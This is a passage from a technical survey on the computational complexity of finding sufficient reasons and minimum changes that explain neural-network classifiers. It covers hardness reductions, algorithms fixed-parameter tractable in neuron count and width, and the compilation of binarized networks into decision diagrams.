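| 11 | 35 | W(Maj)[11] | W(Maj)[40] |

If W(Maj)[11] is larger than W(Maj)[10], minimum change is strictly harder for 35 hidden layers than for 5. In general, if every level of the hierarchy is larger than the one before, minimum change is strictly harder for 9t + 26 hidden layers than for 3t + 2.

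The hardness proof turns a majority circuit into a network in three steps.

1. It flattens the circuit. A path with at most t large gates passes through at most t + 1 clusters of small gates. Each cluster depends on a constant number of wires, so an OR of ANDs can replace it, at a cost of two gates per path. With one new output gate, the depth is at most t + 2(t + 1) + 1 = 3t + 3.
2. It replaces each majority gate by two ReLU neurons in the same layer. For a gate with five inputs whose sum is s, these are max(0, s − 2) and max(0, s − 3). The first minus the second is 0 when s is at most 2 and 1 when s is at least 3. The output gate becomes the output neuron, which leaves 3t + 2 hidden layers.
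3. It asks for the fewest changes from the all-zeros input. Majority gates never switch off when an input rises, so k changes can flip the output exactly when some k ones satisfy the circuit.

For the upper bound, Barceló and colleagues convert networks back into majority circuits. After they scale all the weights to integers, a ReLU neuron with input z outputs the number of positive integers j for which z is at least j, so a row of step-function neurons, one for each possible j, can replace it. The proof needs small weights and a fixed depth to keep these rows from growing too large. Suppose each layer, including the inputs, has at most 100 units and the weights and biases are integers of at most 10. A neuron in the first hidden layer then outputs at most 1,010, but one in the third can reach about a billion and needs that many step-function neurons to replace it. For any fixed number of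 layers, the total is polynomial, with an exponent that grows with depth.

The rest of the conversion adds four levels of large gates. Two translate "at most k changes to this input" into "exactly k ones", one replaces weighted thresholds with majorities, and one supplies the negations. A network with L layers, counting the output, therefore belongs to level L + 4.

The same proof can be used to compare shallower networks than Barceló and colleagues do. With one hidden layer, L is 2, so minimum change is in W(Maj)[6]. With 23 hidden layers, it is W(Maj)[7]-hard. Minimum change is therefore strictly easier with one hidden layer than with 23 if W(Maj)[6] and W(Maj)[7] differ. The method cannot separate neighbouring depths such as 5 and 6 because the lower and upper bounds are too far apart.

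The comparison between depths assumes that the W(Maj) hierarchy is strict, but the bounds hold without that assumption. The assumption is strong because proving it would also prove that P and NP differ. If P equalled NP, every level of W(Maj) would collapse into FPT.

The problem is hard for both shallow and deeper networks. It is already W[2]-hard with one hidden layer, and trying all sets of at most k changes gives an XP algorithm at every depth. It is fair to call shallow networks more interpretable under the paper's definition, but a fast algorithm for them is still unlikely.

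### Depth and minimum reasons in monotone networks

Barceló and colleagues state the theorem for minimum change only. For monotone networks, it also applies to minimum sufficient reasons.

Suppose a monotone network outputs 0 on all zeros and 1 on all ones. As before, checking a reason on the all-ones input takes one run with every free feature set to 0, so a set of features is sufficient exactly when changing those features from 0 to 1 flips the output on all zeros. For the hollyhock classifier "x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4))", {x1, x2} is both the minimum reason on 1111 and the smallest change that flips 0000.

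The networks in the hardness proof are monotone, so the lower bounds also hold for monotone networks. The upper bounds hold for them too, for any input. If the output is 1, fixing a feature that is already 0 does not help, so we set those features to 0 permanently and ask how many of the others must be 1. If the output is 0, we swap the roles of 0 and 1. This argument fails for general networks, because running the network once is no longer enough to check whether a set of features is a reason.

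A result of Fellows, Flum and colleagues gives a sharper effect of depth, for a narrower class. They study circuits in which each gate outputs 1 when at least c of its inputs are 1, where c is a fixed number. Two ReLU neurons can simulate such a gate in the same way as a majority gate. The difficulty of deciding whether k ones can satisfy the circuit depends on its depth:

| Depth of the circuit | Finding k ones that give output 1 |
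|---|---|
| Constant | in P |
| Bounded by a function of k | W[1]-complete |
| Unlimited | W[P]-complete |

W[P] is the class for Boolean circuits of any depth, and it contains every level of the W-hierarchy. The constant-depth case is easy because few ones are needed. The output gate needs c inputs that are 1, each of those needs c more, and so on. A circuit of depth d therefore needs at most c^d ones. With c = 2 and d = 3, we only need to check sets of up to eight features. The networks that simulate these circuits are monotone, so the table also describes their minimum sufficient reasons on the all-ones input. Here the difference between constant depth and depth that grows with k rests only on the standard assumption that W[1] is larger than FPT.

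Majority gates differ because their threshold grows with the number of inputs. A gate with 1,000 inputs outputs 1 only when at least 501 of them are 1, so even a shallow majority circuit may need many inputs set to 1 to output 1.

### Limiting depth, weights and reason size together

Limiting depth alone leaves the weights and the length of the explanation free. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study what happens when several limits apply at once. Their main subject is explanations made of neurons. A circuit, in their sense, is a part of the network that accounts for its behaviour, and not a Boolean circuit like those above. They formalise several kinds of query:

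- A sufficient circuit is a sub-network that gives the same output as the whole network, on one input or on all inputs.
- A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, which makes it a hitting set.
- Ablation, clamping and patching queries look for a small set of neurons that controls the output when we remove them, hold them at a fixed value, or give them their values from another input.
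- Gnostic neurons are neurons that respond strongly to one list of inputs and not to another.
- Sufficient reasons are sets of input features, as in the rest of this subject.

For sufficient reasons, Adolfi and colleagues use a reduction from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has k nodes that are all connected to each other. It needs one hidden layer:

1. Each node of the graph becomes a feature.
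2. Each edge uv becomes a hidden neuron max(0, xu + xv − 1), which is on when both of its ends are 1.
3. The output neuron gives 1 when at least k(k − 1)/2 hidden neurons are on, which is the number of edges in a clique of k nodes.
4. The input is all ones, and the question is whether it has a sufficient reason with at most k features.

The graph must have at least k(k − 1)/2 edges, because with fewer the network would always output 0 and the empty set would be a sufficient reason. A graph with fewer edges cannot contain a clique of size k, so the reduction can reject it directly.

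Take a graph with four nodes and the edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, and let k = 3. The output is 1 when at least three edge neurons are on. Since the network is monotone, we can check each set of three features by setting the fourth to 0.

| Fixed features | Edge neurons still on | Output | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 12, 13, 23 | 1 | yes |
| x1, x2, x4 | 12 | 0 | no |
| x1, x3, x4 | 13, 34 | 0 | no |
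| x2, x3, x4 | 23, 34 | 0 | no |

The only sufficient set of three features is the only triangle in the graph. If the edges instead form a square (12, 23, 34 and 14), every set of three nodes keeps only two edge neurons on, so no three features are sufficient and the minimum reason contains all four. In general, k nodes have k(k − 1)/2 edges between them only if they form a clique, and fewer than k nodes never have that many.

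This network has one hidden layer and one output, every weight is 1, and the largest bias depends only on k. Clique is W[1]-complete, so Adolfi and colleagues conclude that the minimum-size question stays W[1]-hard even when depth, the number of outputs, the weights, the biases and the size of the reason are all treated as parameters at once.

For general networks, the earlier tautology argument proves more: the question is coNP-hard even when all these parameters are constants and k is 0.

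The clique reduction is still useful because its hardness comes from a different source, the choice of features. One run of the clique network checks any proposed reason, so trying every set of k features takes polynomial time for each fixed k. But keeping the network shallow and its weights tiny does not make the choice fixed-parameter tractable.

We can use the same graph to prove hardness for sufficient circuits by making each node a hidden neuron instead of a feature. A single input, set to 1, switches on all the node neurons, which feed the edge neurons in a second hidden layer. We then ask whether a sub-network with at most k + k(k − 1)/2 hidden neurons can keep the output at 1. Such a sub-network needs k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons, which leaves at most k node neurons, so those nodes must form a clique. Explaining this network by its input features would be trivial because it has only one.

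Some weaker queries about neurons are easy at any depth. One is to find a sufficient circuit and a neuron whose removal breaks it. Suppose removing all the neurons together changes the output. We can put the neurons in a list, keep only the first half, and test whether the output stays the same. If it does, we try a shorter list, and if not, a longer one. This binary search ends with two lists that differ by one neuron, where the longer list is sufficient and the shorter one is not. For a million neurons, it takes about 20 tests. The circuit may be much larger than the smallest sufficient one, and we can't choose which neuron the search finds.

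Adolfi and colleagues find sufficient-reason problems tractable for some combinations of parameters. These combinations all limit the number of features n, so brute force over the 2^n inputs is an FPT algorithm.

| Parameters | Minimum-size question |
|---|---|
| Depth, outputs, weights, biases and reason size | W[1]-hard |
| Number of features | FPT |
| Largest layer, counting the inputs as a layer | FPT |
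| All neurons, counting the inputs | FPT |

The third row covers only networks with few input features as well as narrow hidden layers, because Adolfi and colleagues count the input layer in a network's width. A network of width 20 therefore has at most 20 features, and brute force works at any depth. In this report, width covers only the hidden layers, so a narrow network can have thousands of features, which makes brute force infeasible. The clique reduction does not settle that case either, because it needs a hidden neuron for every edge of the graph.

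## Networks with very few hidden neurons

A cap on the number of hidden neurons is the strictest size limit so far, though it still allows any number of input features. With yes/no features and large weights, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete even with only two hidden ReLU neurons. With real-valued features, checking is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of hidden neurons, but finding a minimum reason is still NP-hard with two hidden neurons. In binarized networks, all three questions take polynomial time for any fixed number of hidden neurons.

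### Two neurons that measure a distance

A network with one hidden neuron computes either a constant or a perceptron, so the greedy algorithm applies. If z is the hidden neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, the output neuron compares a multiple of max(0, z) with a threshold. Since max(0, z) never falls as z rises, the output is either constant or switches once, at a fixed value of z, as a perceptron's output does.

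Two hidden neurons can make the output switch twice as the weighted sum of the features increases. Let the weights be positive integers, s the weighted sum, and t an integer target. The hidden neurons compute max(0, s − t) and max(0, t − s). At most one of them is nonzero, so their sum is |s − t|, the distance from s to the target. If the network outputs 1 when this distance is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, it outputs 0 only when s = t, because s and t are integers.

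Suppose the weights are 3, 5, 6 and 7, the target is 11, and each feature is named by its weight. On the input 1111, the sum is 21 and its distance from the target is 10, so the output is 1. The 16 possible inputs all have different sums, and only the input with features 5 and 6 on and features 3 and 7 off has sum 11.

| Fixed features | Can the sum be 11? | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes, 5 + 6 | no |
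| 3 | no | yes |
| 5 | yes, 5 + 6 | no |
| 6 | yes, 5 + 6 | no |
| 7 | no | yes |
| 5 and 6 | yes, 5 + 6 | no |

To reach 11 we have to switch off both 3 and 7, so fixing either of them blocks the only bad completion. The minimal sufficient reasons are {3} and {7}, and features 5 and 6 are irrelevant. In a perceptron, the irrelevant features are always the ones with the lowest costs. Here they have the two middle weights, so sorting the features by weight no longer helps.

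For general weights, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when no subset of the weights adds up to t. Deciding this is the complement of subset sum, so checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete with two hidden neurons. With target 17 in the example, no subset adds up to t, so the network is constant and the empty set is a sufficient reason. If all the weights together add up to t, the input 1111 would have output 0, but then the subset-sum question is already answered. Unless P = NP, there is not even an XP algorithm with the number of hidden neurons as the parameter.

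The proof requires large weights. If the weights are small integers, the question can be answered in polynomial time using the table of achievable totals used for the perceptron.

### Relevance with two neurons

One equation with large coefficients can replace many equations with small ones. For example, if each feature is 0 or 1, then x1 + x2 = 1 and x2 + x3 = 1 both hold exactly when 10(x1 + x2) + (x2 + x3) = 11. Two hidden neurons can therefore test a long list of equations at once and output 0 only when all of them hold. This makes deciding relevance Σ2p-complete, as it is for networks of any size.

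The reduction starts from generalized subset sum, a Σ2p-complete problem. Given positive integers u1, …, up and v1, …, vq and a target T, it asks whether we can choose some of the u's so that no choice of v's brings the combined total to T. Let U and V be the sums of all the u's and all the v's. The network has a target feature t, a feature zk for each vk, and five features ai, bi, ci, di and ei for each ui. It outputs 0 exactly when these equations all hold:

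1. ai + bi = 1, for every i.
2. bi = ci + di, for every i.
3. t + di + ei = 1, for every i.
4. The sum of all ui(ai + di) and all vk zk is T if t = 1, and U + V if t = 0.

The fourth condition is also linear, because its right-hand side is U + V + (T − U − V)t. On the input, t and every ai, bi and ci are 1, and the rest are 0. The first equation fails, so the output is 1.

When t is 1, every di is 0, and the equations require the u's with ai = 1 and the v's with zk = 1 to add up to T. When t is 0, the total can reach U + V only if every zk is 1 and every di equals bi, which makes every ci 0. These equations have a solution for every way of choosing between ai and bi.

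Suppose t is relevant, so that some sufficient reason S stops being sufficient without it. Removing t then allows a bad completion with t = 0. In that completion every zk and ci differs from the input, so S cannot contain any of them. S also contains at most one of each pair ai and bi. It may contain some di or ei, but these are 0 in every bad completion with t = 1, so fixing them rules out none of these completions. S therefore corresponds to a choice of u's, and because S is sufficient, no choice of v's reaches T. Conversely, if such a choice of u's exists, we fix t and the matching feature from each pair. This set is sufficient, but dropping t allows the bad completion with t = 0, so t is relevant.

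### Real-valued features and on/off patterns

If the features of the first example can take any value between 0 and 1, freeing some of them lets the sum vary continuously from the total of the fixed weights up to 21. The output is 0 when the sum lies strictly between 10 and 12, so a set is sufficient exactly when its weights add up to at least 12. The minimal sufficient reasons are now {5, 7}, {6, 7} and {3, 5, 6}. Neither {3} nor {7} is sufficient any more, and every feature is relevant.

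These longer reasons are easier to check. Each hidden neuron is either on, with a sum of at least 0, or off, with a sum of at most 0. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is linear in the features, so a linear program can find the lowest output sum among completions that match the pattern. If the lowest sum is below the threshold for any pattern, the set is not a sufficient reason for output 1. For output 0, we find the highest sum instead.

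| First neuron | Second neuron | Lowest distance with 3 and 7 fixed | Lowest distance with 5 and 7 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 | 1 |
| off | on | 0 | no such completion |
| on | on | 0 | no such completion |
| off | off | 0 | no such completion |

The last two patterns occur only when the sum is exactly 11. The distance is always at least 1 when 5 and 7 are fixed, so 5 and 7 form a sufficient reason.

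With r hidden neurons there are at most 2^r patterns, which is 1,024 for r = 10 and about a million for r = 20. Each linear program takes polynomial time even if the weights are huge, so checking is FPT in r, with no limit on the number of features. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses the same argument for reachability, which asks whether some allowed input produces an output in a given set. It concludes that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons is bounded.

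The method fails for yes/no features because a linear program may return fractions. For the two-neuron network with target 17, the program could set feature 5 to 0.2 and the others to 1, for a sum of 17, although no yes/no input reaches 17. Requiring whole numbers turns each linear program into an integer program with one variable per free feature, and subset sum is a problem of that kind.

A ReLU network can make real-valued features binary, but this takes extra neurons. Sälzer and Lange give each feature x a pair of neurons that compute max(0, 1/2 − x) and max(0, x − 1/2). For x between 0 and 1, their sum is 1/2 at x = 0 and x = 1 and smaller everywhere else. Requiring n such pairs to total n/2 therefore forces every feature to be 0 or 1. This repairs an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues, whose gadget was meant to accept only values near 0 or 1 but also accepts every value in between.

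Adding one neuron per clause then encodes a formula with three literals per clause. For n variables and m clauses, the network has one hidden layer of 2n + m neurons and outputs 1 only on satisfying assignments. It outputs 0 when every feature is 1/2, so the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

This also limits how much 2^r can be improved. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, implies that no algorithm decides satisfiability for these formulas in time 2^o(n + m). An algorithm that checked reasons in time 2^o(r) would make that possible. The base might be reduced below 2, but under the ETH the time must still grow exponentially with the number of hidden neurons.

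### Listing only the patterns that occur

Many of the 2^r patterns may match no input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* describes an algorithm that avoids most of them by working through the layers in order. It starts with the whole input space as a single region. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes cut the space into smaller regions. Within each region the first layer is linear, so the second layer's neurons also switch along hyperplanes, which cut the region further. The algorithm discards regions with no interior and solves a linear program on each remaining region.

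When we check a sufficient reason, only the free features count as dimensions. Suppose three features are free and the hidden layer has 20 neurons. Twenty planes cut three-dimensional space into at most 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 regions, compared with 1,048,576 patterns. With two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the bound is 1,351², or about 1.8 million, compared with about a trillion patterns. This reduction disappears when many features are free, which is the case whenever the reason is short.

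Verification can be hard even for networks with few inputs. The same paper proves that deciding whether a network with L hidden layers can produce a positive output is W[L]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs. If depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single real input, because each added layer can fold the input line again and multiply the number of regions. Limiting the number of hidden neurons avoids both difficulties, since the 2^r bound holds for any number of inputs and any arrangement of the neurons in layers.

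Checking a sufficient reason is just as hard in the worst case when the free features can only move within a radius ε, however small ε is. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard on any set of inputs that contains a small ball. The proof starts with networks that have no biases, so halving the input halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Changing the biases then shifts this behaviour from the origin to any chosen input.

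The pattern method also requires knowing the weights exactly. If the weights can vary, as they do in some analog hardware, the network multiplies one unknown by another, so linear programming no longer applies. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that verification then becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks with no ReLU neurons and weights that can vary only within a very small interval.

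### Why fast checking does not find a minimum reason

With real-valued features and few hidden neurons, the deletion procedure finds a minimal reason in n checks, so finding one is also FPT in r. To find a minimum reason, we still have to choose which features to fix.

Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard for networks with two hidden neurons. Such a network can output 1 only when two perceptrons both output 1, with one hidden neuron per perceptron measuring how far it falls short of its threshold. On the all-ones input, changing a feature to 0 can lower the two perceptrons' sums by different amounts. A set of fixed features is sufficient when no change to the free features can bring either sum below its threshold. Finding a minimum reason therefore means freeing as many features as possible while keeping both sums from falling below their thresholds.

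Take the costs 3, 5, 6 and 7 for the first perceptron again, and subtract each from 10 to get the costs for the second:

| Feature | First cost | Second cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 3 |

If the slacks are 11 and 9, we can free two features only if their first costs add up to at most 11 and their second costs to at most 9. The two costs of each feature add up to 10, so the second condition means the first costs add up to at least 11. Both conditions therefore hold only when the first costs add up to exactly 11, as those of B and C do. Freeing three features is impossible because their costs would total 30 and the slacks total only 20, so the minimum reason is {A, D}. If the slacks are instead 14 and 6, the first costs of two free features would have to add up to exactly 14. No pair meets this condition, so the minimum reason has three features.

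In general, this construction encodes the problem of deciding whether exactly m of the given integers add up to a target, which is NP-complete. Checking a reason for this network takes a single run with every free feature set to 0, whether the features are yes/no or real-valued. The greedy algorithm fails because freeing a feature can have little effect on one perceptron but a large effect on the other, so no single order of freeing features works for both.

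As with the perceptron, the hardness depends on large weights. If the costs are small integers, we can build a table of the largest number of features we can free for each pair of totals.

### Grouping the inputs of a binarized network

In a binarized network with r neurons in one hidden layer, each feature has r outgoing weights, each −1 or +1. There are only 2^r possible lists of weights, so with thousands of features and a few neurons, many features must share a list. Features with the same list are interchangeable, and a hidden neuron's sum depends only on how many features with each list are +1.

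The network below has seven features and two hidden neurons without biases. It outputs −1 only when both hidden neurons output −1. Every input feature is +1, so both sums are 3 and the output is +1.

| Features | Weight to first neuron | Weight to second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | +1 | +1 |
| x4, x5 | +1 | −1 |
| x6, x7 | −1 | +1 |

To check whether {x1, x2} is sufficient, let p be 1 if x3 is +1 and 0 otherwise. Let q be the number of +1s among x4 and x5, and s the number among x6 and x7. The two sums are 1 + 2p + 2q − 2s and 1 + 2p − 2q + 2s. In a bad completion, both sums must be negative, but they add up to 2 + 4p, which is positive. The set is therefore sufficient, even though each neuron can be switched to −1 on its own. Fixing x1 alone is not sufficient, because setting x2 and x3 to −1 and choosing q = s makes both sums −1.

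For a larger network, we go through the at most 2^r patterns of hidden outputs that would change the decision. For each pattern, we check whether some whole number of +1s for each type produces it. This is an integer program with at most 2^r variables. Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer programming is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of variables, so checking is FPT in r. This limit on the number of variables doubles with each extra neuron, from 32 for five neurons to 1,024 for ten, so the guarantee is useful only for very small r. Dynamic programming over the hidden sums is an alternative.

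Grouping also helps us choose features. Changing the sign of a feature and all its weights does not change the network's behaviour, so we can assume that every input feature is +1. Whether a set is sufficient then depends only on how many features of each type it contains. In the example, a set is sufficient exactly when it contains at least two of x1, x2 and x3, so the three pairs of these features are the minimal reasons and the other four features are irrelevant.

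With 100 features split evenly among four types, there are 26^4 = 456,976 combinations of counts to check, compared with 2^100 sets. When the number of types, r, is fixed, the number of combinations is polynomial in the number of features, so we can find a minimum reason by checking them all. To decide whether a feature is relevant, we look for a sufficient combination that stops being sufficient when we remove one feature of its type. Both questions are therefore in XP.

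| Question, for a fixed number of hidden neurons (at least 2) | ReLU, yes/no features | ReLU, real-valued features | Binarized, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | coNP-complete | in P | in P |
| Minimum size | NP-hard and coNP-hard | NP-complete | in P |
| Relevance | Σ2p-complete | NP-complete | in P |

The ReLU columns assume weights written in binary. Relevance is NP-hard for real-valued features because it is already NP-hard for a perceptron.

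Grouping also works for ReLU networks if the weights from the features take only a few different values. With D distinct weights and r hidden neurons, there are at most D^r types of feature, and for each on/off pattern of the neurons an integer program finds the lowest or highest output sum. Checking is therefore FPT in r and D together, however large the weights are. The subset-sum network is hard because nearly every feature can have a different weight, so few features can be grouped.

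### Other results by neuron count

Froese and colleagues study two other properties for which the number of hidden neurons is a useful parameter. A ReLU layer is injective if different inputs give different outputs. The single neuron max(0, x) is not injective, because it maps every negative number to 0, but the pair max(0, x) and max(0, −x) is. We can test a layer with m neurons in about 2^m steps by checking that the neurons that are on in each region determine the input. If the ETH holds, no algorithm runs in 2^o(m) time.

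An algorithm can decide whether a layer with d inputs is injective in about (d + 1)^d steps, times a polynomial. It searches for a region where the active neurons do not determine the input, and at each step it picks a neuron to switch on from at most d + 1 candidates. With three inputs, that is at most 64 branches, even if the layer has thousands of neurons. Verification with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, so under standard assumptions no algorithm for it runs in time f(d) times a polynomial, for any function f.

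The second property is surjectivity, which means that a network with one real-valued output can produce every real number. A network with one hidden layer of m neurons and no biases is surjective if its output is positive in one direction and negative in another. Froese and colleagues show that at most 2^(m+1) directions need testing, so deciding surjectivity is also FPT in m.

Most parameterized work on sufficient reasons concerns models other than neural networks. Ordyniak and colleagues studied trees and rule lists and plan a second part on binary decision diagrams. Rychlicki (2026), in *Parameterized complexity in graph theory, logic and machine learning*, covers the same models and their ensembles, with parameters such as explanation size and model width. Many of Ordyniak and colleagues' hardness proofs start from the problem of deciding whether a model gives every input the same output,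 which is also why explaining the two-neuron network is hard.

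## Narrow binarized networks of any depth

For binarized networks of any fixed width, checking a sufficient reason, finding a minimum one and deciding relevance all take polynomial time at any depth. Extra layers barely affect how hard the decisions are to explain, because the later layers receive only the signs that the first hidden layer outputs.

### Listing the sums of the first layer

Suppose a binarized network has n features and w neurons in its first hidden layer. Before the bias is added, each neuron's sum lies between −n and n in steps of 2, so it has n + 1 possible values. The w sums together have at most (n + 1)^w combinations. Two inputs with the same combination get the same output, whatever the later layers do, so to check a set of features we only need to know which combinations its completions can reach.

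Dynamic programming lists the achievable combinations of the w first-layer sums one feature at a time, just as it lists a perceptron's achievable totals. For a fixed feature, we add its contribution to every combination on the list. For a free feature, we replace each combination with two, one for each value of the feature, and remove duplicates. After the last feature, we run the remaining layers on every combination on the list.

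For example, take a network with four features and two hidden layers of two neurons each, where every neuron outputs +1 if its sum is at least 0:

- In the first layer, h1 has the sum x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 and h2 has the sum x1 + x2 − x3 − x4.
- In the second layer, g1 has the sum h1 − h2 − 1 and g2 has the sum h2 − h1 − 1.
- The output neuron has the sum g1 + g2 + 1.

The output is +1 exactly when h1 and h2 differ. If every feature is +1, the first-layer sums are 4 and 0, so h1 and h2 are both +1 and the output is −1.

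| After processing | Sums with x1 and x2 fixed | Sums with x1, x3 and x4 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| x2 | (2, 2) | (2, 2), (0, 0) |
| x3 | (3, 1), (1, 3) | (3, 1), (1, −1) |
| x4 | (4, 0), (2, 2), (0, 4) | (4, 0), (2, −2) |

Fixing x1 and x2 keeps both sums nonnegative, so the output stays at −1 and {x1, x2} is sufficient. The four completions of this set produce only three distinct pairs of sums. The larger set {x1, x3, x4} is not sufficient, because it allows the sums (2, −2), which make h1 and h2 differ.

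With 100 features and three first-layer neurons, the neurons' sums can take at most 101^3 = 1,030,301 combinations of values, compared with about 10^30 possible inputs. Listing these combinations feature by feature takes at most about 51 million steps, each adding one feature's contribution to a combination, since the list is short when few features have been processed. The later layers receive only the signs of the three sums, so we can run them once for each of the eight possible sign patterns, rather than for every combination, and store the outputs in a table.

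The network can therefore have many wide later layers, as long as the first layer is narrow. Narrowing only the later layers doesn't help, because we can take a hard-to-explain network with one wide hidden layer and add any number of one-neuron layers, each copying the output of the one before, without making the network easier to explain.

With the table, we can also extend the integer programs from the previous section to deeper networks. We solve one program for each sign pattern that changes the decision, so checking a reason is FPT in the width of the first layer for networks of any depth.

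The dynamic program quickly becomes impractical as the first layer grows. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so with 15 first-layer neurons the bound is 785^15, or about 3 × 10^43. But the number of free features matters more than the total. If only 20 pixels are free, there are at most 2^20 completions, about a million, however wide the network is. The first checks in the deletion procedure are therefore fast, but the later ones, with hundreds of free pixels, are slow.

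### What a narrow binarized network can compute

Binarized networks often need to be wide. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) notes that a binary network needs considerably more neurons than a non-binary one to reach acceptable accuracy.

Parity shows why extra depth cannot always make up for a narrow first layer. Flipping any feature changes the parity, so it must change the output of at least one first-layer neuron. A neuron with weights of −1 and +1 changes its output only when the number of features that agree with its weights crosses its threshold. With 100 features, each neuron detects at most 8% of all possible flips, counted over every input and every feature, so the first layer needs at least 13 neurons, whatever layers follow. A ReLU network can compute parity with two neurons per layer, using the halving method described earlier, because its neurons pass on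 the size of a sum as well as its sign.

The dynamic program also works for ReLU networks with yes/no features if the weights into the first hidden layer are small integers. If they are at most B in absolute value, each neuron's sum has at most nB + 1 possible values, so there are at most (nB + 1)^w combinations. For 100 features, B = 10 and three neurons, that is about a billion. The biases and the weights in later layers can be any size, because we never list the sums they produce.

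A ReLU neuron can output many different values, so instead of tabulating eight sign patterns, we have to run the remaining layers on every reachable combination of outputs. Checking is still in XP with width as the parameter, at any depth. The argument fails if the first-layer weights are large, as in the two-neuron subset-sum network, or if the features are real-valued, since they can produce infinitely many sums.

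### Choosing which features to keep

To find a minimum reason, we also have to choose a set of features. The groups of interchangeable features from the previous section depend only on the first-layer weights and the input values, so they work at any depth. There are at most 2^w groups, and we only need to choose how many features to keep from each.

The four-feature network has two groups, {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}. We can keep zero, one or two features from each, which gives nine choices instead of 16 sets. The dynamic program finds that a choice is sufficient exactly when it keeps both x1 and x2, so {x1, x2} is the minimum reason.

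Dropping a feature from the second group never makes a sufficient choice insufficient, so x3 and x4 are irrelevant.

| First-layer neurons | Groups | Choices for 100 features, split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 456,976 |
| 3 | 8 | about 1.1 billion |
| 4 | 16 | about 6 × 10^13 |

Each choice needs its own check, which for three neurons can involve a million combinations of sums. For each fixed width w, the number of choices is polynomial in n, with exponent 2^w. This puts the minimum-size and relevance questions in XP but leaves open whether they are in FPT.

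The same argument covers ReLU networks with yes/no features if B is fixed along with the width, since there are then at most (2B + 1)^w groups. This is useful only for tiny weights. With three neurons and B = 10, there can be 9,261 groups, so 100 features might each be in a different group. If B can grow with the number of features, checking still takes polynomial time for a fixed width, but the grouping argument no longer bounds the number of choices.

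### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

The dynamic program has to run again for every reason we check. If we need many explanations from one network, we can instead convert the network once into an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a decision diagram in which every path tests the features in the same order. The conversion starts with no features fixed and merges partial inputs that have produced the same sums. For 100 features and three first-layer neurons, the OBDD has at most about 25.5 million decision nodes, whatever the depth of the network. We can then check any reason in time linear in the size of the diagram.

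*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to single neurons with step functions and yes/no inputs. One example neuron outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. Rounding gives A + B − C ≥ 1, which is the same Boolean function. Setting A leaves a smaller neuron on B and C with a new threshold. Setting A = 1 and B = 0 leaves the same condition on C as setting A = 0 and B = 1, so the two paths can share a node. With integer weights, the diagram has on the order of nW nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The best general bound for real weights is on the order of 2^(n/2).

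The precision of the weights also matters in practice. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 256 black or white pixels. Over ten training runs, accuracy averaged about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten compilations ran out of memory.

For a whole network, Shi and colleagues connect the neurons' circuits and compile the result into a sentential decision diagram (SDD). In an SDD, the inputs of an AND gate share no features, and at most one input of an OR gate is true at a time. SDDs can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs, and combining two of them takes polynomial time. But each combination can produce a circuit as large as the product of the two sizes, so compiling a network can take exponential time even when each neuron compiles efficiently.

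It worked well on their image classifier, which had two convolutional layers and was 98.74% accurate at telling 0s from 1s. The first layer had at least 49 neurons, far too many for a useful bound based on width, but the SDD had only 5,900 nodes. One likely reason is that each first-layer neuron reads only nine pixels, which limits the connection graph but not the width.

A short explanation can reveal a weakness in a network. Shi and colleagues used the SDD to find that three white pixels were a sufficient reason for classifying one image as a 0. They then filled in the other 253 pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0.

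Networks with the same architecture can compile to circuits of very different sizes. Shi and colleagues trained two networks with the same structure but different random seeds to tell 1s from 2s. One had an accuracy of 98.18% and an SDD of 1,298 nodes, and the other had an accuracy of 96.93% and an SDD of 203 nodes. The network with the smaller SDD was also more fragile, since flipping its decision took an average of 3.62 pixel changes over all possible images, compared with 11.77 for the other.

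*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compiles binarized networks one layer at a time. Each neuron becomes a diagram that counts agreeing inputs. When adding a layer, the method considers only the patterns that the previous layer can output. The table below gives its times for digit classifiers over all possible inputs, with an upper limit on the number of first-layer combinations for comparison.

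| Features | Hidden layers | Smaller of 2^n and (n + 1)^w | Compilation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 65,536 | 0.78 seconds |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 65,536 | 28 seconds |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 7 × 10^10 | about 3 hours |
| 64 | 10 | 1.3 × 10^18 | stopped after 8 hours |

The last network is the narrowest, but its 64 features made it the hardest to compile. A width of 10 is already too large for the polynomial bound to be much use.

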